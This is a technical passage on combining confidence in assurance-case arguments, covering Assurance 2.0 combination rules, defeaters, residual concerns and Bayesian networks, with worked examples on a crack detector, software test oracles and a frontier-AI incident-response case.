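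The small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it isn't evidence that 69 percent is the right figure for "serious attacks may stay undisclosed". Averaging 50 answers reduces the differences between runs even if every answer is too high. Users can also change the spread by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Barrett and colleagues chose a high temperature because a low one made the copies too similar, and a lower setting would have narrowed the spread without adding any information. The 50 copies also had the same training, so they are likely to share mistakes that a panel of people from different organisations might not.

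The Metaculus questions had definite answers, but some of the defeaters do not. Serious attacks clearly can stay undisclosed, so the 69 percent must refer to something narrower, such as the chance that undisclosed attacks are common enough to undermine the argument. The panel's good calibration on settled questions doesn't show that it interprets such wording correctly. The seven averages are so close together that the model may also be giving about two-thirds to any worry that sounds plausible. Barrett and colleagues could check this by adding invented defeaters that experts know to be false.

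Reproducibility is still useful because a reviewer can rerun the procedure, read the prompts, add a piece of evidence and see how much the estimate changes, which is hard to do with a committee that met once. Newer models may also give better estimates than GPT-4o-mini did. Testing this would require a set of old safety cases whose defeaters engineers have since confirmed or ruled out, with the outcomes withheld from the model.

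## Combining claims by the Assurance 2.0 method

Once every leaf has a confidence value, an assessor needs a combination rule, a formula that turns confidence in subclaims into confidence in the claim they support. Assurance 2.0 has several, and the choice between them can affect the result more than the inputs do. For example, subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 can give their parent claim a confidence of 0.55 or 0.997, depending on how the assessor thinks they support it.

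### The order of work

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, assessors look for defeaters and resolve them, then judge whether the remaining argument is sound, and only then calculate how strong it is.

Anyone reviewing a case can attach a defeater to it. The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the developers have to change the argument or the system. If the investigation refutes it, the argument stands, and they can keep a record of the exchange for later reviewers who have the same worry. They can also accept a defeater as a residual concern if its risk is small enough.

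Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) why a confirmed defeater usually leaves a claim unsupported rather than false. Suppose the evidence for S, the sideclaim that experts do as well on images as at the structure, came from a trial whose inspectors already knew where the cracks were. That would invalidate the evidence without showing that S is false. A false subclaim also leaves its parent unsupported rather than false, because the parent might still be true for some other reason.

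An argument is sound if the subclaims and sideclaim of each step entail the claim above them, and if reviewers accept the justification for every step and the weight of every piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby want this judgement to be indefeasible, meaning reviewers are confident that no credible new information would change it. This standard is demanding but falls short of certainty. A developer could replace thorough tests with cheaper ones and still have a sound case, and the numbers are meant to show how much confidence is lost by doing so.

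Assurance 2.0 checks soundness before calculating confidence because a calculation is a poor way to find faulty logic. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that other methods give implausible results because they use one number to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is, and their replies to published counterexamples rely heavily on having checked soundness first. But reviewers have to accept a claim as true before anyone calculates that it is, say, 85 percent likely to be true, and the method sets no threshold below which they should refuse to accept it.

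The crack detector would probably fail the check. Nobody has resolved the defeater that experts might find more cracks in person, so S and the top claim are both unsupported. A strict assessor would stop there, but during development people often want to know how much an open problem matters. Clarissa, a set of software tools for Assurance 2.0, lets them leave a challenged claim's confidence unchanged, lower it or set it to zero, and see the effect on the claims above it, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe. The detector calculations below are exploratory in this sense.

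### The earlier rules

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules, both based on the probability that all the subclaims are true. For two claims, A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the claims are independent, P(B given A) is the same as P(B), and the assessor can multiply the two confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby also defended this product rule for claims that are not independent. They reasoned that in a sound argument, an assessor judges each claim in a context where the others are true, so the figure for B is already P(B given A). They accepted that some people would find this too bold.

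The more cautious rule, sum of doubts, works however the claims are related. The chance that at least one of several claims is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. Writing c for a confidence and d for the matching doubt, 1 − c:

confidence in the parent ≥ 1 − (d1 + d2 + … + dn)

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the confidence is zero. This lower bound is one of the Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination of events when only their separate probabilities are known, not how the events are related. The upper bound is the probability of the least certain claim, since the claims cannot all be true with a higher probability than that. For subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the probability that all three are true lies between 0.55 and 0.80.

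The two rules nearly agree when doubts are small. For three subclaims and a sideclaim, all at 0.99, both give 0.96. But the results fall quickly as an argument grows. If each of those four claims rests on four more, and so on, the product rule gives 0.85 for an argument of two levels, about 0.5 for three and less than 0.08 for four, where sum of doubts reaches zero.

A low figure can be correct. An argument of that shape with four levels has 256 leaves, and if each has an independent 1 percent chance of being false and safety depends on all of them, 8 percent is about right. A more serious complaint is that the result depends only on the leaves. Two arguments with the same leaf confidences get the same result, however the steps between the leaves and the top claim are organised, and deleting a branch raises the figure.

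The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, shows why this is a problem. For less critical software, developers can argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements. For more critical software, they have to add low-level requirements between them, because people trust two small steps more than one large one. But the extra step adds evidence, and each added piece that is less than certain lowers the calculated confidence. Developers could correct for this by multiplying by a factor that reflected how well they had justified each step, but they had to choose the factor by judgement.

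Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both rules from general use in a note dated August 2025. Their December 2025 report repeats the decision and explains that the old rules treat every group of subclaims as a list of things that must all be true, whereas subclaims can support a parent in different ways, for example by covering different circumstances or by checking the same thing by different methods. In 2022 they had expected any good estimate to lie between the results of the two rules, but several of the new rules can give figures above both. They still suggest using the old rules as a supplement, because a sharp drop in confidence can point to a weak subclaim.

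### The new rules

In the new method, an assessor considers all the scenarios consistent with what they know and gives each a probability. Confidence in a claim is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is true. A concern is a scenario in which the claim is false. Subclaims raise confidence by eliminating concerns, and the right rule for combining subclaims depends on how much the concerns they eliminate overlap.

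Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing has not achieved the coverage the developers wanted, so they add static analysis, which examines the code without running it. This is a diversity argument, in which different lines of evidence support the same claim. Together, the two methods eliminate everything that either eliminates, and subtracting the overlap avoids counting it twice:

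confidence in the parent = c1 + c2 − overlap

If the methods are independent, static analysis eliminates the same share of the concerns that testing covers as it does of all concerns, so the overlap is c1 × c2. The formula then simplifies to:

confidence in the parent = 1 − (d1 × d2)

This rule is called the product of doubts. With 95 percent confidence from testing and 90 percent from static analysis, the doubts are 0.05 and 0.10. Their product is 0.005, so the combined confidence is 99.5 percent.

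When confidence in each subclaim is low, the result depends heavily on whether the subclaims are independent. Two subclaims at 49 percent give 74 percent by this rule, but the true figure is 49 percent if they eliminate exactly the same concerns and 98 percent if they eliminate none in common.

When one subclaim eliminates only concerns that another has already eliminated, the parent claim's confidence is the higher of the two subclaims' confidences. Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment. They see little use for it except as a cautious lower limit for a diversity argument when nobody can justify that the subclaims are independent. It corresponds to the Fréchet lower bound on the probability that at least one of several claims is true. For testing and static analysis, it gives 95 percent.

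Subclaims can also cover separate conditions, such as different hazards. The assessor then judges each confidence within its own partition, weights it by the partition's share of the total concern or risk, and adds the results:

confidence in the parent = w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + … + wn × cn

The weights must add up to 1, and the partitions must cover everything without overlapping. An argument over two hazards therefore needs a third partition for cases where both occur. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60 percent of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30 percent from the other alone and 10 percent from everything else. Confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 give a weighted average of 0.905. If the weights are equal, the result is the plain average.

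The cumulative rule is for subclaims that build on one another and are all necessary. It applies the formula for P(A and B) without assuming independence:

confidence in the parent = c1 × P(claim 2 given claim 1) × P(claim 3 given claims 1 and 2)

For subclaims whose dependence is more tangled than a sequence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian network for that step.

Here are all the rules applied to the same three subclaims, with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

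| Rule | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All subclaims are needed, and nothing is known about their dependence | 0.55 |
| Product of confidences | All are needed, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Cumulative | All are needed, and each builds on those before it | 0.761 |
| Plain average | They cover separate conditions of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | They cover separate conditions with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
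| Containment | One eliminates every concern that the others do | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | They support the same claim independently | 0.997 |

The cumulative result assumes that the second claim has a probability of 0.89 given the first, and the third a probability of 0.95 given the first two. The doubt about the parent falls from 45 percent in the first row to 0.3 percent in the last, a factor of 150, although the evidence has not changed.

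### Multiplying by the sideclaim

Whichever rule combines the subclaims, the assessor multiplies the result by confidence in the sideclaim, as at the leaves. Multiplication assumes that the truth of the sideclaim does not affect confidence in the subclaims. If it does, the assessor has to judge confidence in the subclaims assuming the sideclaim is true. The assessor can also include a factor for the strength of the inference itself. For example, confidence of 0.80 in a single subclaim, 0.95 in the inference and 0.90 in the sideclaim gives a combined confidence of 0.684.

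For testing and static analysis, the sideclaim is that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If the assessor is 90 percent confident of that, the combined confidence drops from 99.5 percent to about 89.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from this that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But 89.5 percent is less than the 95 percent from testing alone, so adding static analysis has apparently lowered confidence in the claim.

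This happens because multiplying by the sideclaim gives the parent no credit at all in scenarios where the sideclaim is false. If the methods turn out not to be independent, the developers lose the benefit of combining them, but they still have the test results. Allowing 95 percent confidence in that case gives a very different total:

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99

Plain multiplication suits a sideclaim such as S, because the test on images has little bearing on the top claim if S is false. It lowers confidence too much when a sideclaim's failure would only remove some extra support.

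### The incident-response case

Bloomfield and Rushby take their example of the cumulative rule from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The parent claim is that an AI developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day (48 percent).
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection (81 percent).
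- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false (56 percent).

Barrett and colleagues made up the underlying figures to illustrate the calculation. The doubts add up to 1.15, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives about 22 percent, or about 20 percent with a further sideclaim included.

The cumulative rule also gives 22 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here, because the wording of each later subclaim already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. That holds only if the assessors made the same assumption when they judged the confidences. A company whose monitoring catches every attack within a day may be well run in other ways, and Barrett and colleagues point out that the three steps might share staff and a budget. If success at detection raised the confidence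 for updating the safety case to 0.90, and success at both raised the confidence for taking the model offline to 0.70, the result would be 30 percent.

The parent claim is also easier to satisfy than the three subclaims together. It allows seven days in total, so a developer who took two days to detect an attack could make up the time by updating the safety case in three days. The 22 percent is the chance of meeting every separate deadline, so it is a lower limit on confidence in the parent claim.

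### Conclusions more certain than their support

Averaging and the product of doubts seem to conflict with the check for soundness. A sound argument needs every subclaim to be true, and the probability that all three subclaims in the table are true is at most 0.80. Yet the weighted average gives 0.865 and the product of doubts gives 0.997.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their method differs greatly from the usual way of combining logic and probability. They respond that soundness and confidence are different questions. Reviewers judge soundness by asking whether all the subclaims are true, and confidence by asking in what share of the possible scenarios the subclaims have eliminated the concerns about the parent claim.

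This answer works if the parent claim can be true when one of the subclaims is false, as with "The program contains no unreachable code." If testing alone would establish that claim, a mistake in the static analysis does not make it false, so the parent can be more probable than either subclaim. Reviewers who require both lines of evidence to hold up set a stricter condition for accepting the case, which is compatible with a high probability for the parent.

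Even here, the product of doubts can also count the same prior belief twice. In Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, the whole space starts out as doubt, and all the confidence gained comes from evidence. But the confidence passed up from each leaf is a posterior, so it already includes prior belief.

Suppose the errors of testing and static analysis are independent, both when the program has unreachable code and when it does not. Bayes' theorem then gives the combined confidence in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by its doubt:

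combined odds = (odds after testing alone × odds after static analysis alone) / prior odds

Testing alone still gives the assessor 95 percent confidence and static analysis alone gives 90 percent, but the combined figure now depends on the assessor's confidence before seeing either result.

| Prior confidence | Combined confidence by Bayes' theorem | By the product of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
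| 0.80 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

In the last row, the static analysis does not change the assessor's confidence, which was already 0.90. Good's measure would be zero, so reviewers who used it should reject this evidence before anyone combines it. The error in the middle row is harder to catch because the static analysis does support the claim, but multiplying the doubts leaves 0.5 percent doubt, while Bayes' theorem leaves 2.3 percent. An assessor can avoid this problem by recording the prior and using the odds formula.

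Whether a weighted average is right depends on the wording of the parent claim. In the example with two hazards, suppose the claim is that the system will cope with the next hazardous event, and the weights are the probabilities that the event falls in each partition. The event will fall in only one partition, so the weighted average of 0.905 is the probability that the claim is true. It can exceed 0.80 because the least certain subclaim probably won't apply to that event.

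Now suppose the claim is that the system copes with every hazard. The claim is false if the system mishandles even one, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's own definition, confidence in it can be no higher than 0.80, and is 0.684 if the subclaims are independent. The 0.905 is the share of the risk that the assessor expects the system to handle, which a decision-maker may well want to know, but it is not the probability that the claim is true.

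The same problem arises when the partitions are components. A claim that every component is free of faults requires all the subclaims to be true, and averaging would hide a bad component among many good ones. An average would suit a claim about one component picked at random, but a safety case rarely has to establish such a claim.

The wrong rule is easy to choose. In a later example in the same report, Bloomfield and Rushby average 99 percent confidence in a specification, 92 percent in the test oracle and 97 percent in the claim that the software passed its tests, to get 96 percent confidence that the software is correct. This breaks the condition they stated for averaging, because the specification, the oracle and the test results are not separate conditions of which only one applies. The probability that the whole chain of reasoning holds could not exceed 92 percent, and it would be about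 88 percent if the three were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example to make a different point, that treating such subclaims separately misses their dependence. If the oracle is wrong, for instance, passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the software is correct.

### Applying the rules to the crack detector

The top claim about the crack detector needs all three parts of its argument. Good results on the test images (A) count only if those images resemble the ones met in service (B) and experts do as well on images as at the structure (S). The cumulative rule is therefore the right one. Assuming that the confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 would not change if the other claims were known to be true, it gives:

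0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.513

The sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0.45. An assessor who wrongly treated A and B as separate partitions of equal weight would average them to 0.925 and multiply by S to get 0.555. An assessor who wrongly treated them as diverse evidence for the same claim would get 0.995 × 0.60 = 0.597.

Both wrong answers are too high if S is independent of A and B, which is the assumption that justifies multiplying by S. Under that assumption, the probability that all three claims are true is at most 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Neither answer looks absurd, because both are below the 0.60 for S, so a reviewer has to compare the rule with the meaning of the claims to find the error. A case should therefore name the rule used at each step and the reason for it.

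All four results are far below the plain average of 0.82 and would fall to zero if S were certainly false, so they reflect the weakness in S.

The results also help in choosing between tests. A larger set of test images that raised A from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the cumulative figure only from 0.513 to 0.535. A successful site trial that raised S to 0.95 would increase it to 0.81. The trial would also produce a much larger increase under the other three calculations, although the absolute figures differ. Bloomfield and Rushby want the numbers for this kind of comparison. The results are less helpful to an owner with a fixed pass mark, because at a mark of 0.55 whether the detector passed would depend on the rule chosen.

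### Residual concerns

Developers accept some defeaters as residual concerns because they cannot remove them or choose not to. For example, a system might be designed to survive the failure of one sensor, although two could fail on the same mission. Or people reviewing the warnings that a static analysis tool could not settle might make mistakes. Reviewers ignore residual concerns when they judge soundness, so the developers have to show that ignoring them is safe. For each concern, the developers consider how likely they are to have misjudged it and what the worst consequences would be.

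Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One instance is above the acceptable risk | Developers must remove or reduce it |
| Minor | One instance is acceptable, but many together might not be | Developers must keep track of the number |
| Manageable | A group of minor risks whose number and total severity are acceptable | It can stay in the case |
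| Negligible | Even many instances together are acceptable | It can stay in the case |

Unresolved warnings from a static analysis tool are typically minor, and ten might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Warnings about programming style might be negligible.

When calculating confidence, an assessor can leave out the remaining concerns, because their risk has already been classified as acceptable. Alternatively, the assessor can estimate the probability that a concern will have no effect and pass that figure up the argument like any other confidence. The result then depends on how many concerns remain. If each warning has an independent 0.1 percent chance of involving a serious fault, ten warnings multiply confidence by about 0.99 and a hundred multiply it by about 0.90.

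The classification depends on estimating the risk, and Barrett and colleagues found no method for doing so in Assurance 2.0. They tried to classify a doubt about whether monitoring would detect a new type of cyberattack in time. Accepting that doubt as residual requires estimating how much harm an undetected attack could do. But the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee what new attacks will look like, so there is little to base the estimate on. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the surrounding systems could withstand an attack that monitoring misses. They also propose a separate category for doubts about external conditions that the developer can't control.

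The doubt about S is too large to accept in this way. The assessor gives the doubt a 40 percent chance of being justified, and if it is, the detector could miss a crack in a structure that people use. The doubt is therefore significant, and the detector's owner has to run the site trial or settle for a narrower top claim. A claim that the detector in service matches experts looking at the same photographs would need only A and B, and the cumulative rule would give it a confidence of about 0.86.

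## Modelling dependence with Bayesian networks

Misjudging the dependence between subclaims A and B of the crack detector hardly matters. Their confidences are 0.95 and 0.90, so the probability that both are true lies between 0.85 and 0.90 however they are related. Treating them as independent gives 0.855. Dependence matters much more when combining diverse evidence. In the example of testing and static analysis, with doubts of 5 and 10 percent, the joint doubt is 0.5 percent if the two are independent, but it can reach 5 percent if static analysis goes wrong whenever testing does.

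An argument that needs both A and B fails if either is false, so its total doubt is the sum of the doubts about A and B, minus a small correction for their overlap. In a diversity argument, the overlap is the only remaining doubt, and the product-of-doubts rule assumes a size for it. With a Bayesian network, an assessor can describe where the overlap comes from and calculate it. The idea of applying such networks to safety cases goes back at least to *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks* (1995).

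### Variables, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and arrows between them. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the probabilities of the second. Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases* (Gattani, 2023) uses a common teaching example in which a sprinkler and rain can both make grass wet. The probability that the grass is wet is 0.99 with both, 0.9 with the sprinkler alone, 0.8 with rain alone, and 0 with neither.

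The calculation can run against the arrows as well as along them. Someone who sees wet grass should raise their probability for both causes, rain and the sprinkler. If they then learn that it rained, they should lower their probability for the sprinkler, because the rain already explains the wet grass. Similarly, a long run of passed tests could mean that the software is good or that the tests are bad.

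For the crack detector, suppose the condition of the surfaces in service affects both B and S. Heavy rust would make the service images less like the test images, and it would also hide cracks from an expert who only has a photograph. The assessor gives clean surfaces a probability of 0.80 and fills in the tables with these invented figures:

| Probability that the claim is true | Clean surfaces | Rusty surfaces |
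|---|---|---|
| B: the test images resemble those met in service | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| S: experts do as well on images as at the structure | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Overall confidence in B is still 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90, and confidence in S is still 0.60. But the two claims now tend to be true together:

P(B and S) = 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.56

Independence would give 0.54. If A is unrelated to the surfaces, confidence in the top claim rises slightly, from 0.513 to 0.532.

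The network is more useful when new information arrives. If engineers discover that B is false, the probability of clean surfaces drops to 0.40 and confidence in S drops from 0.60 to 0.40, although nobody has tested S. If a successful site trial raises confidence in S to 0.95, it also raises confidence in B to about 0.93 and in the top claim to 0.84. Without the link between B and S, confidence in the top claim would reach only 0.81, so the link makes the trial slightly more valuable.

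### Testing with a doubtful oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby use software testing to show how a network handles complicated dependencies. Their basic network has four variables: the specification, the system, the test oracle and the test result. Engineers derive both the system and the oracle from the specification, so the specification has an arrow to each. The system and the oracle each have an arrow to the test result. A mistake in the specification can therefore affect both the system and the test that should have caught the problem.

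The specification has a 99 percent chance of being correct. If it is, the system has a 99 percent chance of being correct too, and otherwise only 50 percent. The oracle is usually correct if the specification is and almost never correct if it isn't. The printed table for the test result gives these chances of a pass:

| | Correct oracle | Faulty oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
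| Incorrect system | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby then add a variable for whether the specification is testable, meaning that tests derived from it are likely to reveal mistakes. They suppose that 95 percent of correct specifications are testable but only 20 percent of incorrect ones, and that the oracle is more often correct when the specification is testable. They report these results:

| | Any specification | Testable specification required |
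|---|---|---|
| An incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| A correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| The system is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The system is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The printed inputs give about 14 percent and 7.6 percent, not the figures in the first row. The published figures would follow only if the 30 percent entry were about 86 percent. With either value, requiring a testable specification cuts the risk by nearly half or more.

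Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose the inputs arbitrarily, so none of these figures describes a real project. The exercise still shows which relationships matter. The oracle's correctness was only an assumption in the original argument, but the network shows that much of the risk comes from the oracle. An oracle is hard to assess directly, but engineers can check whether the specification is testable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that similar reasoning may explain some of the 71 objectives that DO-178C sets for the most critical aircraft software. One is to ensure that engineers can verify each low-level requirement.

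Little of the final 99.49 percent comes from testing, because the network's inputs already imply a 98.5 percent chance that the system is correct before anyone runs a test. By the published figures, a correct system is only three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, or about seven and a half times as likely if the specification is testable.

### When more good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, use a similar network to work out how much a second line of evidence, or leg, adds to the first. The safety claim is that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leg is a run of tests without a failure, and the other is a successful formal verification of the system against its specification. The tests rely on the oracle and the verification relies on the specification, so the combination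 is weaker if mistakes in the oracle and the specification are linked. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a faulty specification.

In one example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. This is a worthwhile gain, although multiplying the doubts would have given 0.014. The example is also more favourable than its description suggests. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but the probabilities they list make the association negative. The oracle has a 71 percent chance of being correct when the specification is wrong and a 38 percent chance when it is right. The same formula would give a combined doubt of 0.069 if the two were independent, and 0.091 if they had a positive association of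 the same size.

The effect is clearer when the specification and the oracle each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong and the system passes 4,602 tests. Passing that many tests would justify 99 percent confidence in the claim if the oracle were certain to be correct and every failure rate had been equally likely beforehand. Littlewood and Wright report the middle row below, and their formula gives the other two.

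| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after verification only | Doubt after tests only | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 0.12 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 0.12 | 0.088 | 0.104 |

In the last row, adding a successful verification to the tests increases the doubt from 0.088 to 0.104. The tests have already removed nearly all the doubt that applies when the specification and oracle are right. The remaining doubt is about the case where both are wrong. Verification always succeeds in that case but sometimes fails when the specification is right, so a success makes it more probable that both are wrong.

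A more extreme example starts with 80 percent confidence in the claim. Confidence rises to 99.96 percent after 10,006 tests without a failure, then falls to 96.71 percent when a successful verification is added. The assessor is almost certain that the specification is right but thinks that less than 1 percent of systems built to a correct specification are perfect. An imperfect system almost never passes verification against a correct specification. A success is therefore about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the assessor's doubt about the specification from 0.04 percent to 3.7 percent. In this example, a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the tests lose their value when the specification is wrong.

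Favourable evidence from a single leg can also reduce confidence. In another example, an assessor starts 99.6 percent confident in the claim, and 17,921 tests without a failure reduce that to 67 percent. The assessor expects that, if the specification is right, the system will fail about once in 2,500 demands. That rate would satisfy the claim but produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. Seeing none makes the assessor suspect the oracle, and then the specification.

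New evidence lowers confidence in a claim if, given the evidence already in hand, it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. Good's measure, conditioned on the earlier evidence, is then negative. This can happen when both legs rely on assumptions that tend to fail together and a failed assumption makes a good result easier to get.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce such a reversal. They accept that some of their inputs look unrealistic. Their pessimistic assumptions also make a reversal easier to produce, since a real system can fail verification against a wrong specification. They found no case in which tests lowered confidence after a successful verification. They prove that passing tests cannot lower confidence in the stricter claim that a system never fails, because such a system is certain to pass.

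A smaller gain than expected is probably a more common problem than a reversal. In the middle row of the table, adding formal verification to the tests reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062. An assessor who multiplied the two separate doubts would expect about 0.009.

### Drawing the arrows by hand

SERENE, a European project of the 1990s, developed a method in which analysts build a network directly from what they know about the system. CORDIS's *Safety and risk evaluation using Bayesian nets* describes the method as a way of preparing an argument for the safety of a programmable system. Graydon and Holloway explain that analysts draw on reusable patterns called idioms. *Safety Arguments*, an account of the method, gives a typical dependency in which the number of defects that testers find depends on how many the developers introduced and how accurate the testing is. Because the network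 includes arrows from both causes, finding few defects is not automatically evidence in the software's favour.

A network built in this way can include any dependencies its authors think of, but reviewers may find it hard to challenge. Missing arrows are also assumptions, so anyone who accepts the diagram of Littlewood and Wright's network, which has only six variables, accepts 26 basic statements about which variables are irrelevant to which others, given what else is known. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that the SERENE network replaces the written argument. A reader can see the 95 percent in the oracle's table but needs a separate explanation of why that value was chosen.

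Littlewood and Wright were surprised by how hard even their simplified model was to understand. They derived a formula with 12 adjustable inputs to see how each one affected the result. Analysts more often enter one set of numbers into a software tool and read off the answer, and Littlewood and Wright warn that this can lead them to trust the answer more than they should. Someone who entered the numbers for the 96.71 percent example might never have noticed that the verification lowered confidence.

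### Noisy gates

Tables also grow quickly. A claim with ten true-or-false subclaims needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, which would take assessors many hours to fill in. Hobbs and Lloyd replace the full table with a formula called a noisy gate. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) count one choice per step for the type of gate, one for a figure called the leakage, and one for the link weight of each subclaim, so a step with ten subclaims needs 12 choices.

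A noisy-AND gate applies when every subclaim is needed. The leakage is the chance that the parent claim is false even if every subclaim is true, and a link weight measures how far belief in the parent falls if that subclaim alone is false. For example, suppose the parent is the narrower claim that the crack detector in service matches experts who look at the same photographs, which rests on A and B. The leakage might be 0.02 and the weight for A 0.9, with a lower weight of 0.5 for B because the detector might cope with unfamiliar images. In the usual form of the gate, belief in the parent is 0.98 if both subclaims are true, and each false subclaim multiplies it by one minus its weight.

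| A | B | Chance of this case | Belief in the claim | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.855 | 0.98 | 0.838 |
| True | False | 0.095 | 0.49 | 0.047 |
| False | True | 0.045 | 0.098 | 0.004 |
| False | False | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.000 |

The contributions add up to about 0.89. Multiplying the confidences in A and B would give 0.855, because the product leaves out the cases where either is false.

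A noisy-OR gate models subclaims that can each support the parent claim alone. Its leakage is the chance that the parent is true even if every subclaim is false, and each true subclaim raises belief in the parent according to its weight. With no leakage, full weights and independent subclaims, the gate gives the same result as multiplying the doubts in the subclaims.

The simplification can remove the interaction that an assessor most needs to model. Suppose an assessor fits a noisy-AND gate to three entries in Bloomfield and Rushby's test table: 100 percent when everything is correct, 50 percent with a faulty oracle, and 5 percent with an incorrect system. The gate then sets the fourth entry to 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5 percent, where the table has 30 percent. In the gate, a faulty oracle can only make a test more likely to fail, but a faulty oracle helps an incorrect system to pass. With the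 gate's figure, an incorrect system would pass only about 4 percent of the time. Gates also do not model dependence between the subclaims themselves, so analysts still have to add arrows for shared causes.

BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company prepared a GSN version of its argument because external auditors expect that format, and a Bayesian network version to convince its own safety engineers. The network let them express doubt and give some parts of the argument more weight than others.

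### Translating the argument automatically

Denney, Pai and Habli build a network that roughly mirrors the written argument. Assessors rate each source of uncertainty at the bottom of the network on the five-level word scale mentioned earlier. According to Graydon and Holloway, every variable above is a weighted average of those below it, so "computation correct", for example, combines "specification correct" and "proof correct".

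Bloomfield and Rushby object that this adds the complexity of a network without its main benefit. An assurance argument records which claims support which others, but not that a mistake in the specification would also spoil the oracle, so a program that reads only the argument cannot find that link. They make the same criticism of Zhao and colleagues, who apply standard patterns to every step. Nešić and colleagues also derive a network from the argument, but use it to calculate a lower limit on belief.

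The crack detector example supports the objection. A direct translation of its argument would have arrows only from A, B and S to the top claim, so it would treat the three as independent. If the top claim needs all three, the network gives 0.513, the same as multiplying the three confidence values. If engineers discovered that B was false, confidence in S would stay at 0.60, whereas it fell to 0.40 in the network that included the condition of the surfaces. A weighted average would be worse. With equal weights, it would give about 0.82, the same figure as the scorecard that hid the weakness in S.

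The objection is weaker for an argument that uses the same evidence twice. If an author cites one test report for two claims, a program could represent the report as a single variable with two arrows, and the translation would include that dependence. A translation can also serve as a first draft, but engineers would still have to do the difficult part, which is adding the missing causes. Littlewood and Wright note that there is no standard way to combine separate networks for two legs into one, because modelling the variables that link the legs is a separate task.

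Bloomfield and Rushby keep their ordinary combination rules as the default and use a network only for steps with complex dependencies. Trying to draw the network should reveal those dependencies. For a common combination of evidence, they prefer a separately justified theory. For example, engineers know that a certain kind of unit testing detects some classes of fault, so a theory could combine it with a static analysis that detects others. Such a theory would rely on evidence about which faults each method finds, instead of a guess about how much the methods overlap.

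### Networks for learned components

Shared causes are common in machine learning, because the same data and the same people's judgements often shape both a model and its tests. The network in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* has a variable for the training data. It should also have one for the instructions given to the people who label the data, since these instructions have the same role as the specification in Bloomfield and Rushby's example.

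Suppose a developer trains and tests a crack detector on photographs that people marked using the same guide. If the guide is sound, 90 percent of such detectors are adequate, and the test passes 95 percent of the adequate ones and 5 percent of the rest. A detector that passes then has about a 0.6 percent chance of being inadequate. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the guide tells people to ignore hairline cracks. Any detector trained on those marks is inadequate, but it still passes 95 percent of the time because the test marks leave out the same cracks. The chance that a detector is inadequate after a pass rises to about 6 percent, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the possible flaw in the guide. More test images marked in the same way would not reveal the flaw, but asking someone to mark a sample without the guide might.

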